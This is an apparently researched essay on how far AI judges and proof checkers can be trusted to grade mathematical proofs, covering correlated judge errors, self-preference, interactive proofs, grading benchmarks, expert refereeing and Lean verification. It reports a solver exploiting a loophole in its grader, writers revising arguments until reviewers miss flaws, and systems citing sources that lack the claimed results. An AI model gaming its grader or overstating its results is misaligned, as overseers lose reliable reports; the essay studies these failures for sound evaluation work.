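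Now suppose that 15 points of each judge's 20-point error rate come from a common cause, such as a false lemma that all the judges learned from the same textbooks. On 15% of proofs, every judge is wrong. On the other 85%, the judges err independently, and each is wrong with probability 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%. A majority of three is right on 99.0% of those proofs, which is 84.2% of all proofs. Adding judges can only raise the 99.0% towards 100%, so no panel of this kind can be right more than 85% of the time.

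| Judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, 15 points shared | Unanimous verdict wrong, independent errors | Unanimous verdict wrong, 15 points shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.2% | 1.5% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 84.8% | 0.1% | 19.3% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 84.99% | 0.0004% | 23.3% |

In the last column, going from three judges to nine makes a unanimous verdict less trustworthy. A larger panel is more likely to include a judge that makes a mistake of its own, so it agrees unanimously on the right answer less often, but the common cause makes all the judges wrong together just as often.

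People can't tell from one unanimous vote whether the judges' errors are independent. They have to check the verdicts against cases that somebody has settled in another way.

### Errors that language models share

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared the majority vote of nine models from seven families with the result expected from independent judges. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it was the one 100 people chose most often. On average the models were right about 68% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote, but the actual majority reached only 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

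The overlap can be expressed as an effective number of independent judges,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, the panel is worth k judges, and if ρ is 1, it is worth one. Kohli measured ρ at 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

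Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a model that differed from most people was not always mistaken. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent judges on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. People share errors too, and by a rougher estimate, ten people's answers were worth between four and six independent ones.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors may overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, even though the models came from three different companies, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of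 them alone. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that, among 130 models answering multiple-choice questions, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them.

Adding weaker models can make a panel's judgments more independent, but a panel without them may still do better. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open models were barely correlated (about 0.07). Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok did better.

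Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share, and they show that a single correlation figure can mislead. When they built a test in which a group of judges failed together, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority had become less reliable. None of these experiments used research mathematics, where the overlap in judges' mistakes could be quite different.

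### When a model judges its own work

A judge may be especially bad at finding mistakes in its own work. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of machine-written proofs with human grades, compared four models as judges. Three judged their own proofs less accurately than the other models' proofs. OpenAI's o3, for example, correctly judged 77% of its own proofs and 85–88% of the others'.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether computer programs would pass tests, which anyone can check by running the programs. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Yet it was about 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. The ratio was below two for most of the other judges. In another experiment, using a panel of judges reduced the bias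 but did not remove it.

Self-preference may be an extreme case of shared error rather than favouritism. The producer and the judge are the same model, so a model that writes faulty code because it has misunderstood the task may misunderstand it in the same way when it judges the code. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. In its tests on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias.

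Other studies suggest that judges' preference for their own output is smaller or less consistent. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements confused bias with quality, since a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down, and three showed no clear bias either way. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that judges of university-level proofs showed almost no preference for models from their own family, after adjusting for human grades of the proofs.

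Using a grader from a different model family, as the pipeline in *10 Problems* does, is a sensible precaution. But in mathematics it may remove only a small bias, and it cannot reliably remove mistakes that models from different companies share.

### Revising until the reviewer agrees

A judge that comments on drafts can create another problem, because the comments show the producer what the judge will approve. In Google DeepMind's *AI co-mathematician* (May 2026), one AI agent writes a report, which may contain a proof, and several others review it. The writer revises the report until every reviewer approves, and the reviewers stay the same in every round.

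The developers describe two ways this fails. Sometimes the writer can't repair a flaw but revises the argument until the reviewer no longer detects it. The developers call this false consensus and say it is relatively rare, but that such arguments can also be hard for people to untangle. At other times the agents never agree, and as the revisions and rejections continue, the reasoning often becomes more and more hallucinated. People who work with these systems call this a "death spiral".

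False consensus can happen without any attempt to deceive. The reviewer's objections show the writer which flaws the reviewer can see. Each revision removes or hides some of these, so the flaws that survive tend to be the ones the reviewer can't see.

Repeated submission can get a faulty proof approved even if the producer learns nothing from the reviewer's objections. If a reviewer rejects a faulty proof 90% of the time and a producer submits 20 faulty versions, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, assuming the verdicts are independent. Approval in the twentieth round can therefore be much weaker evidence that a proof is correct than approval at first reading.

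*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a severe failure in an earlier system for solving olympiad problems, which revised its proofs in response to an internal grader. On 28 of 30 hard problems, the grader gave the final proof full marks in five separate readings, but most of those proofs were completely wrong. The five readings were not independent checks, because the same grader did them all. Dang and colleagues found that the solver had been exploiting a loophole in the grader's instructions. The failure was discovered because the benchmark used another grader, which had solutions written by people.

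Their own system gives the model a better chance of contradicting its own claims. When a proof stalls, the model picks out the unproved claims the proof depends on. Fresh copies that have not seen the proof then try to prove each claim, while others try to disprove it. A reviewer reading a persuasive argument may miss a false lemma, but a solver trying to disprove the lemma might succeed. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored 87.6% on the same benchmark, at about $9 per problem. With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 85.7%, compared with 23.8% for a single attempt by the same model.

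A disagreement between agents can also be useful if a person resolves it. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the AI co-mathematician an open question about finite groups. One agent proposed a proof, and a reviewer agent found a gap in it. Lackenby thought the strategy was clever and realised he knew how to fill the gap, and the system then wrote up a complete proof. If the agents had continued until they agreed, they might have hidden the gap.

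### A weak judge and a strong prover

In computer science, an interactive proof is a test in which a weak judge can safely rely on a much more powerful prover, even a dishonest one. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s, and Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson soon applied it to a question about graphs.

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if someone can turn one into the other just by relabelling its points. For example, six points joined in a single ring are not isomorphic to six points joined as two separate triangles, although every point has two neighbours in both. Such differences can be much harder to see in large graphs. Trying every relabelling soon becomes impractical, since even ten points can be relabelled in 3,628,800 ways.

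Suppose a prover claims that two graphs, G and H, are not isomorphic, and the judge can't tell. The judge can test the claim as follows:

1. The judge secretly tosses a coin and chooses G for heads or H for tails.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says whether the shuffled graph came from G or H.
4. The judge compares this answer with the coin.

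If the claim is true, a sufficiently powerful prover can always identify the graph. If the claim is false, a shuffled copy of G looks exactly like a shuffled copy of H, so the prover can only guess, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right in each round. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million.

The judge doesn't need to know how the prover tells the graphs apart or decide whether it sounds convincing. The coin lands before the prover answers, so the answer can't change the result. If the prover's claim is false, the exact definition of isomorphism guarantees that the prover has no information about how the coin landed. The secret coin and the exact statement together supply the independent standard.

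The guarantee disappears if the prover can see or predict the coin flip. A judge should therefore use a real source of random numbers. If the judge is a language model that just picks "heads" or "tails", another copy of the model might predict its choices. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that a redesigned test can use coins that both sides see, but the prover still must not be able to predict the flips.

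Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, including problems that might take it an impractically long time.

The classical theory assumes that the judge carries out every check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends it to people who question a language model and sometimes make mistakes. In this version, one failed check is enough to reject a claim. If a person made a mistake in 2% of rounds, a true claim would pass ten rounds with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, and twenty rounds with probability 67%. Extra rounds catch more false claims but also reject more true ones.

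Zhang and colleagues also require a known limit on how often each check will let a false claim through. Their example is a conference schedule meant to have no conflicts. If it has 50 requirements and breaks one, a check of a randomly chosen requirement finds the conflict only 2% of the time. After 50 such checks, there is still a 36% chance of having missed it, so going through the list once would be better. Spot-checking an ordinary proof has the same weakness, because random checks can easily miss one bad step among thousands of good ones. The graph test is much more effective because a false claim forces the prover to guess in every round.

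An AI judge that reads a proof and gives its opinion comes with no such limit. Even a good average record on past proofs doesn't guarantee one, since a producer could find the kinds of faulty proof that the judge tends to accept.

### What could replace the coin for usefulness

Zhang and colleagues' guarantees cover only statements that are definitely true or false. "This proof is useful to people" is too vague to qualify, but someone could test a narrower claim, such as that students who read an explanation will solve at least 60% of a set of related exercises. The producer would write the explanation first. The judge would then draw exercises at random from the set and give them to students who had read it.

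The random draw would serve part of the coin's purpose, because the producer couldn't tailor the explanation to the exercises without knowing which ones would come up. The students' answers would serve the rest, because they could show that the claim was false whatever the judge thought of the explanation, so the judge wouldn't need to be good at recognising clear explanations. But the test would need people, and it wouldn't show whether the exercises were worth being able to solve.

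Other researchers have designed protocols that treat human judgements as the definition of a correct answer. According to Zhang and colleagues, the task is expressed as a computation that occasionally needs a person to answer a question, structured so that a few answers are enough to expose a false claim. If someone could describe usefulness in this form, a small amount of human judgement might control a large amount of machine work. People would still have to give the answers, and the protocol would treat their mistakes about usefulness as correct. They also couldn't judge a use that nobody had thought of yet, such as the one string theorists later found for Yau's theorem.

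### Judges that certify other judges

People might try to save time by testing only one AI judge, which would then test a more capable one, and so on. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, proposes such an "escalating ladder" for philosophy, where people usually can't verify the answers. Human philosophers would grade an AI system on its reasoning, whether or not they agreed with its conclusions. Developers would use the grades to make the system somewhat better than its graders, and it would then grade the next system.

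The plan depends on judges recognising better work than they can produce. This is plausible for proofs, because people can often follow an argument they would never have found. Dang and colleagues accept that a grader can do this when deciding whether a proof is correct, but they deny that it can reliably measure progress towards one. A grader that can't solve the problem may be unable to distinguish a trivial gap from a fatal one. Usefulness is even harder to judge, because a judge that only reads the work has to predict what people will do with it.

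Each step in the chain guarantees only that a judge satisfied the previous judge. A carpenter who measures each new board against the last one has the same problem. If every board comes out 1 mm longer than the one before, the twentieth copy will be 20 mm too long. If each error is about 1 mm but equally likely to be too long or too short, the twentieth copy will typically be off by 4 or 5 mm. Measuring every board against the original would keep the error at about 1 mm.

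For judges that give yes-or-no verdicts, suppose the first agrees with people in 98% of cases, and each later judge agrees with its predecessor in 98%. If the changes are independent, the nth judge agrees with people in a proportion

½(1 + 0.96ⁿ)

of cases. That is about 83% for the tenth judge and 56% for the fiftieth, hardly better than tossing a coin. If the changes never cancelled out, agreement could fall to 80% by the tenth judge.

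Some of the changes might be improvements, since the first judge and the people who tested it can be wrong. But if each judge passes only successors that agree with it, the judges can't improve. If each judge also passes successors that disagree with it but whose reasoning it rates highly, later judges may improve. They may also learn to produce reasoning whose flaws the judge before them can't detect, so a false consensus could form at any step.

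Bentham's Bulldog suggests developing several AI systems in this way and trusting them where they agree. Their agreement would be good evidence if they could easily have reached different conclusions, but similar training could lead them all to the same mistake. Bentham's Bulldog also acknowledges that careful reasoning might only make an AI system's beliefs more consistent, without correcting a false starting point.

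The same essay describes an idea from Carl Shulman that makes more use of an independent standard. Developers would build AI systems that reason in different ways, see which do best on questions with verifiable answers, and then ask those systems the other questions. Developers could first test a judge of mathematics on theorems that a proof checker can verify. The results would be good evidence of how well it spots faulty steps, but much weaker evidence of how well it predicts what engineers or patients will need.

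People can stop errors from building up by testing later judges directly. If they compare the tenth judge's verdicts with their own on a few hundred new cases, they can estimate its accuracy without knowing how far the first nine drifted. New cases also let the standard change as people's interests do. If each judge only copied the one before it perfectly, the last would still apply the preferences of whoever tested the first.

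## How well AI judges grade written proofs

Researchers have compared AI judges with experts on proofs written in ordinary prose, with widely varying results. In one study, the best AI judge agreed with experts about as often as experts agreed with each other. In another, the best judge passed 38% of the proofs that experts had failed. The studies used different problems, models and measures of agreement.

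### Competition proofs marked right or wrong

The most favourable result comes from *The Open Proof Corpus*, a set of 5,062 proofs written by six AI models in 2025. The proofs cover 1,010 problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, and about 84% of the problems are at high-school level. Thirteen people who had competed at the Olympiad, or reached the last stage of selection for it, marked the proofs correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two markers, who agreed 90.4% of the time.

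AI judges then marked 292 of the proofs. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of them after one reading, and on 90.8% when the researchers took the majority verdict from five readings. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 85.4% after one reading. GPT-4.1 agreed on only 61.4%, which is worse than rejecting every proof, because 64% of them were wrong.

Agreement with a person can differ from accuracy because the person may be wrong. If each person errs with probability p, independently of the other, two people agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². Agreement of 90.4% therefore implies a p of about 5%, and even a perfect judge would agree with one person's verdict only about 95% of the time. If GPT-5's errors were also independent of people's, its 89.3% agreement would mean that it was right about 94% of the time, compared with about 95% for a person. Both accuracy figures would be too high if judges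 shared errors.

The same data suggest that AI judges may be better at comparing proofs than at marking them one at a time. The model o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems, and about 26% of the proofs were correct. When o4-mini marked each proof separately and the researchers picked the proof it rated highest for each problem, 36% of the chosen proofs were correct. When it compared the proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, 47% were correct. A judge can therefore help people choose which proofs to read first even if its verdict on any one proof is unreliable.

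### Good averages and wrong grades

Google DeepMind's ProofAutoGrader seems to come even closer to the experts' grades. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built it by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, a proposed solution, a correct reference solution and marking guidelines. Experts had graded 840 solutions by 14 models to 60 olympiad-style problems, on a scale from 0 to 7. ProofAutoGrader's average grade for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Across 170 of the company's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

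These figures compare averages over 30 solutions, so errors on individual solutions can cancel out. Suppose a grader is typically off by 2 points on a single proof, and is as likely to be too generous as too harsh. Its average over 30 proofs will typically be off by only 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. On the harder problems, the experts' averages ran from 0.2 points for the weakest model to 4.6 for the strongest, so errors of that size would leave the overall pattern intact. Correlation also doesn't measure constant generosity, so a grader that gave every model exactly one point too many would still have a correlation of 1.

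Luong and colleagues also made a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each expert grade coincides with each machine grade. The most common mix-up was between "incorrect", worth 0 points, and "partial", worth 1. If the grader gives 1 point to a worthless proof and 0 to one that makes real progress, both grades are wrong but their average is right. Even when such mistakes don't cancel out, each one changes a model's average over 30 problems by only a thirtieth of a point. They therefore have little effect on comparisons between models, but they could mislead someone deciding which of the two proofs to build on.

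Some of ProofAutoGrader's mistakes were more serious. It did not catch an invalid step that inferred B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C, which fails when A is 5, B is 3 and C is 4. It also rejected an unusual solution because one lemma left out a condition that was easy to supply, although an expert had given the solution 6 out of 7. Luong and colleagues recommend using the grader alongside human checking when a particular proof's grade matters.

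They also tested how well models grade individual proofs without a reference solution or grading guidelines, using 1,000 solutions divided about equally among four grades. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o3, chose the right grade 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model inside ProofAutoGrader, was right 44.3% of the time.

In October 2026, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested newer models in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* and also found them less consistent than experts. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions for two experts to grade. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and weights each disagreement by the square of its size. The two experts scored 0.76. None of the 14 AI models reached 0.70,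 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and without them the best score was 0.53.

Some models were consistently too generous. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave an average of 1.35 points too many on a single reading with the reference solution, and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. Having Gemini grade each solution 16 times and taking its most common grade left its kappa at 0.45. Its kappa rose to 0.63 when it had to defend every possible grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair each defence was. The test is small, though, and errors that people plant may differ from those that models make.

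### University mathematics

*QEDBENCH* draws its problems from ten fields of advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics, which makes them harder than most contest problems in one respect. Five AI models attempted 272 problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, which allowed for small faults in the writing, and 67.7% passed.

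*QEDBENCH* compares how seven AI judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of them, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. The paper also reports each judge's "leniency rate", which was 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro, 39.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 74.8% for Llama.

The leniency rate is the share of faulty proofs that a judge passes. It would be easy to mistake it for the share of passed proofs that are faulty, but the other figures rule that out. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 12.3% of the proofs that the experts passed. If it passed 39.6% of those they failed, its overall pass rate should be

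0.677 × 0.877 + 0.323 × 0.396 = 0.722,

which matches the reported 72.2%. The same calculation implies that GPT-5.2 Pro passed about 91% of the good proofs. It also shows how little an overall pass rate reveals. DeepSeek-V3's was within five points of the experts', but it disagreed with them on about 21% of the proofs, because its two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out.

The judges' mistakes depended on the field. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, Llama's scores were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's and Grok 4's scores were about 0.15 too low, probably because they marked proofs down for omitting routine steps that experts leave out. Some judges were therefore most generous in combinatorics, where the models that wrote the proofs produced many faulty ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example,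 passed on all of its proofs about differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics.

Llama and Qwen gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though GPT-5.2 Pro did not. More detailed instructions didn't help much. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 Pro to penalise advanced theorems that a student would have to prove first, its correlation with the experts' scores fell from 0.69 to 0.67.

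### What a reference solution adds

Giving an AI judge a correct solution to compare with has mixed effects on its accuracy. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 85.4% to 82.7%, and o3's rose from 83.1% to 85.9%. A small model that was among the weaker judges improved the most, from 70.7% to 75.4%. A strong model can often work out for itself whether a school-level proof succeeds, so a correct solution helps it less.

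For partial credit, however, Ospanov and colleagues found that a reference solution and marking scheme together raised agreement with experts by an average of 0.06. The marking scheme may account for much of this, because it lists how many points each step is worth, which a judge can't deduce from the problem. Some small models did worse with the extra material because they couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

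A reference solution may also let a cheap judge grade as well as an expensive one. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges a reference solution and asked them to grade 200 of the solutions that Google DeepMind had released. On whether a solution deserved at least 6 out of 7, the freely available model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-OSS-120B cost about a hundredth as much as Claude. A judge that rejected every solution would have agreed with the experts 71.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement varied between 83% and 88% when Grayzel repeated the test, so the small differences between the three models mean little.

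Grayzel then used three cheap models to judge all 1,000 solutions. The experts had failed about one in seven of the solutions that all three models passed. This overstates how badly the models did, because in 32 of these 45 cases the expert had given 4 or 5 points, and the models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. GPT-5.5 also regraded 40 of the disputed solutions without seeing anyone's grades, and it agreed with the experts on 22 and with the cheap models on 18.

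None of this helps much with a new theorem, because nobody has a reference solution yet. Once someone has one, people already know that the theorem is true, and the judge can only be used to check whether they have a second proof.

### When most submitted proofs are wrong

How far people can trust a pass also depends on what share of the submitted proofs are correct. Suppose an AI system submits 2,000 proofs, of which 100 (5%) are correct, and a judge passes 95% of the correct proofs and, like GPT-5.2 Pro in *QEDBENCH*, 38% of the wrong ones. The judge would pass 95 correct proofs and 722 wrong ones, so only about 12% of the proofs it passed would be correct.

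A success rate as low as 5% is realistic for hard problems. Aletheia's own verifier had already filtered its solutions to Erdős problems, yet only 6.5% of the clearly gradable ones answered the intended question.

The table shows the same calculation for judges from two of the studies. The first three columns of figures give each judge's results in its own study, and the last shows what would happen if it had the same error rates on a batch in which 5% of proofs were correct.

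| Judge | Correct proofs passed | Faulty proofs passed | Passed proofs that were correct | The same, if 5% of all proofs are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro (*QEDBENCH*) | 91% | 38% | 83% | 11% |
| Gemma-4-31B alone (Grayzel) | 95% | 28% | 64% | 15% |
| Majority of three cheap judges (Grayzel) | 91% | 16% | 74% | 23% |
| All three cheap judges (Grayzel) | 78% | 7% | 85% | 37% |

GPT-5.2 Pro and the three unanimous judges look about equally trustworthy, since 83% of the proofs GPT-5.2 Pro passed in *QEDBENCH* were correct, as were 85% of those all three judges passed in Grayzel's study. But two-thirds of all the proofs in *QEDBENCH* were correct, compared with one-third of Grayzel's. If only 5% were correct and the judges' error rates stayed the same, a proof that all three judges passed would be more than three times as likely to be correct as one that GPT-5.2 Pro passed. The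 three judges also had reference solutions, so the comparison doesn't show that cheap judges are better than GPT-5.2 Pro.

For 90% of the passed proofs to be correct, a judge that accepted 95% of correct proofs could pass only about one in 180 wrong proofs. This assumes that the judge is equally good at spotting all wrong proofs, which is unlikely. It would probably do better on a batch of hopeless attempts and worse on proofs that a producer had already revised to satisfy a similar judge.

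None of the grading results so far covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which are newer than all the judges in the table. They may well pass fewer faulty proofs, but readers can't use the calculation for them until someone measures how many they pass.

### Referees and unpublished research problems

Contest and textbook problems have known solutions, which a model may have seen in training. The First Proof project instead uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. In February 2026, *First Proof* (2026) presented the first ten, with encrypted answers. Anyone could try them, but there was no formal grading. The organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. OpenAI used ChatGPT to help verify its model's attempts, but for some problems people then chose the best of several.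 Its submissions therefore don't show what an AI reviewer would have accepted on its own.

For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on 39 solutions from four systems. Each solution went to two or three referees, who did not know which system had written it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An error was minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the correction. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that needed at most minor revisions. On one problem, in geometry, no system made substantial progress.

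The referees often found solutions that worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and then skipped the hardest one, sometimes calling it a "standard argument". Some solutions cited papers that did not contain the results they needed. A system from UCLA based its answer to a probability problem on a false lemma, which it presented as a consequence of published work. The referees constructed a counterexample to the lemma and could not find it in the papers the system cited. A system from Princeton, whose run had suffered technical faults, tried to disprove the existence of a mathematical structure that does exist.

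Other faults concerned credit. Three systems solved a problem about folded strips by adapting a recent proof by the geometer Richard Schwartz. Two of them kept his labels for parts of the figure but did not cite his paper. The referees still passed these solutions because the mathematics was correct, but they thought a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately if a person had submitted it.

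The systems' own checks missed many of these problems. Three of the four systems were harnesses, programs that call a commercial model many times and can have it check its work. Abouzaid and colleagues say that the harnesses tried to verify their citations, but referees found missing or incorrect citations in six of the nine solutions from ProofCouncil, a harness built by a team led from ETH Zurich. UCLA's harness spent $637 on computing for the probability problem and still submitted the false lemma.

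These are failures of the checks inside particular systems, and a separate AI reviewer might have done better. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports to test this. It left out one error-prone system and, from the 30 or so remaining solutions, kept the 16 on which the referees agreed. Of these, 13 were flawed and three were correct. An AI reviewer has to find the same errors the referees found. But three correct proofs are too few to show whether it rejects good work, because a reviewer that wrongly rejected 30% of correct proofs would still pass all three about a third of the time (0.7³). The referees also disagreed about nearly half of the solutions, so experts' verdicts are a less certain standard for research than for school contests.

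First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil solved nine and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. In the second batch, ProofCouncil had solved seven and an older OpenAI model had solved five. ProofCouncil now uses GPT-6 Astra together with models from Anthropic and Google, and its run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. Seven of ProofCouncil's solutions had adequate citations, compared with four of GPT-6 Astra's. Having models check one another's work may explain part of the improvement, but ProofCouncil also had far more computing power to search for proofs.

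The third batch also tested whether a system could tell that it had failed. *From Solvers to Research* explains that a wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. If a wrong solution loses as many points as a correct one gains, a system should submit a proof only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The one system built on a freely available model, Kimi K3, made major errors in every solution it submitted, so it had misjudged its own work. Earlier models had the same weakness. *The Open Proof Corpus* analysed more than 1,700 wrong solutions and found that the models admitted failure in only 114.

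In all these studies, agreement with experts mainly means agreement about whether a proof is correct. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees that a correct and comprehensible solution should never rank below minor revisions, however badly written it was. The third batch scored exposition separately, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for it, although nine of the ten were correct. Those scores give some indication of how useful a solution is to its readers. But mathematicians had supplied every problem from their own research, so nobody had to judge whether the answer was worth having. An AI judge could match the referees on every proof without being tested on that question, which depends on what people later do with the result.

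## What proof checkers settle and what they leave open

Every AI judge tested on written proofs accepted some that were wrong. A proof checker is far more reliable because nobody has to estimate how convincing the argument is. But it will accept a valid proof even if the theorem proved isn't the one intended.

### How Lean checks a proof

This short piece of Lean proves that the sum of two even numbers is even.

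```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines n as even if there is some k with n = k + k. The statement of the theorem runs from `theorem` to `:=`. It assumes that m and n are even and concludes that m + n is even. The rest is the proof. It takes numbers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b, and uses a + b as the number whose double is m + n. A small program called `omega` does the arithmetic.

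A full check has six stages:

1. Lean looks up every term in the statement. `IsEven` leads to the definition in the first line, and `Nat` and `+` lead to definitions in Lean's own library. The statement means whatever these definitions make it mean.
2. Lean turns the proof into a proof term, a single expression in its basic logical language. In this language each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type.
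3. The kernel, a small program that people can audit, works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. It accepts the proof only if they match.
4. The user asks Lean which axioms the proof depends on. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three. One treats statements that imply each other as equal, another allows a choice of an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets people treat equivalent objects as equal.
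5. Someone exports the proof term, with everything it depends on, and runs it through a second kernel that other people wrote.
6. A program called comparator confirms that the producer proved the intended statement. Somebody other than the producer writes that statement in a separate file. Comparator checks that the two statements match and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

The kernel takes no account of how the proof term came about. If `omega` made a mistake, the kernel would reject the proof.

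The next version has a faulty definition.

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := ⟨m + n, rfl⟩
```

The definition is now missing its "+ k", so a number is even if it equals some number, which makes every number even. The text of the theorem statement is unchanged, but the proof only shows that m + n equals itself. The kernel accepts it, a second kernel would too, and the list of axioms shows nothing wrong. Comparator would detect the problem if the separate file had the right definition. If that file had the same mistake, somebody would have to find it by reading the definition, or by testing it and finding that Lean also accepts a proof that 3 is even.

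Researchers have made this kind of mistake in practice. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early attempt to formalise the law of quadratic reciprocity, a famous theorem about primes, in the proof checker Isabelle. No number met the definition of "prime" used in that attempt, so the theorem it stated did not apply to any numbers.

### What people still have to trust

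When the claim is that a formal statement follows from the axioms, the kernel provides the independent standard that premise 1 of the sceptical argument requires. Persuasive writing has no effect on it. An AI reviewer that rejects 90% of faulty proofs will probably pass at least one of twenty faulty versions, but if the kernel and the axioms are sound, the kernel will reject every attempted proof of a false statement. Anyone can repeat the check, including people who trust neither the producer nor the judge.

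Kernels can have bugs. Lean's official kernel has had one that made it unsound, which the developers fixed within four hours of its discovery, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). Comparator users can reduce this risk by turning on a second kernel, called nanoda, so that only one of the two has to be correct, according to Comparator's page on Reservoir, the online index of Lean packages. They still have to trust the sandbox that stops a submitted file from interfering with the check.

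Some proofs depend on much more software than the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) discusses `native_decide`, a command that lets a proof rely on the output of a compiled program. Anyone who accepts such a proof must trust Lean's whole compiler, and bugs there have led to proofs of "False", from which every other statement follows. Comparator rejects proofs that use the command.

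A computer's memory can also fail, but the same failure is very unlikely to occur on dozens of machines. A more fundamental problem is that nobody can prove the axioms consistent without assuming something else. But most human mathematics relies on comparable assumptions, so this is no special reason to doubt a machine's proof.

A claim may be true even if nobody has found a formal proof for a checker to verify. The AI that produced the claim may have failed to find a proof that exists, or may have translated the claim badly into the checker's formal language.

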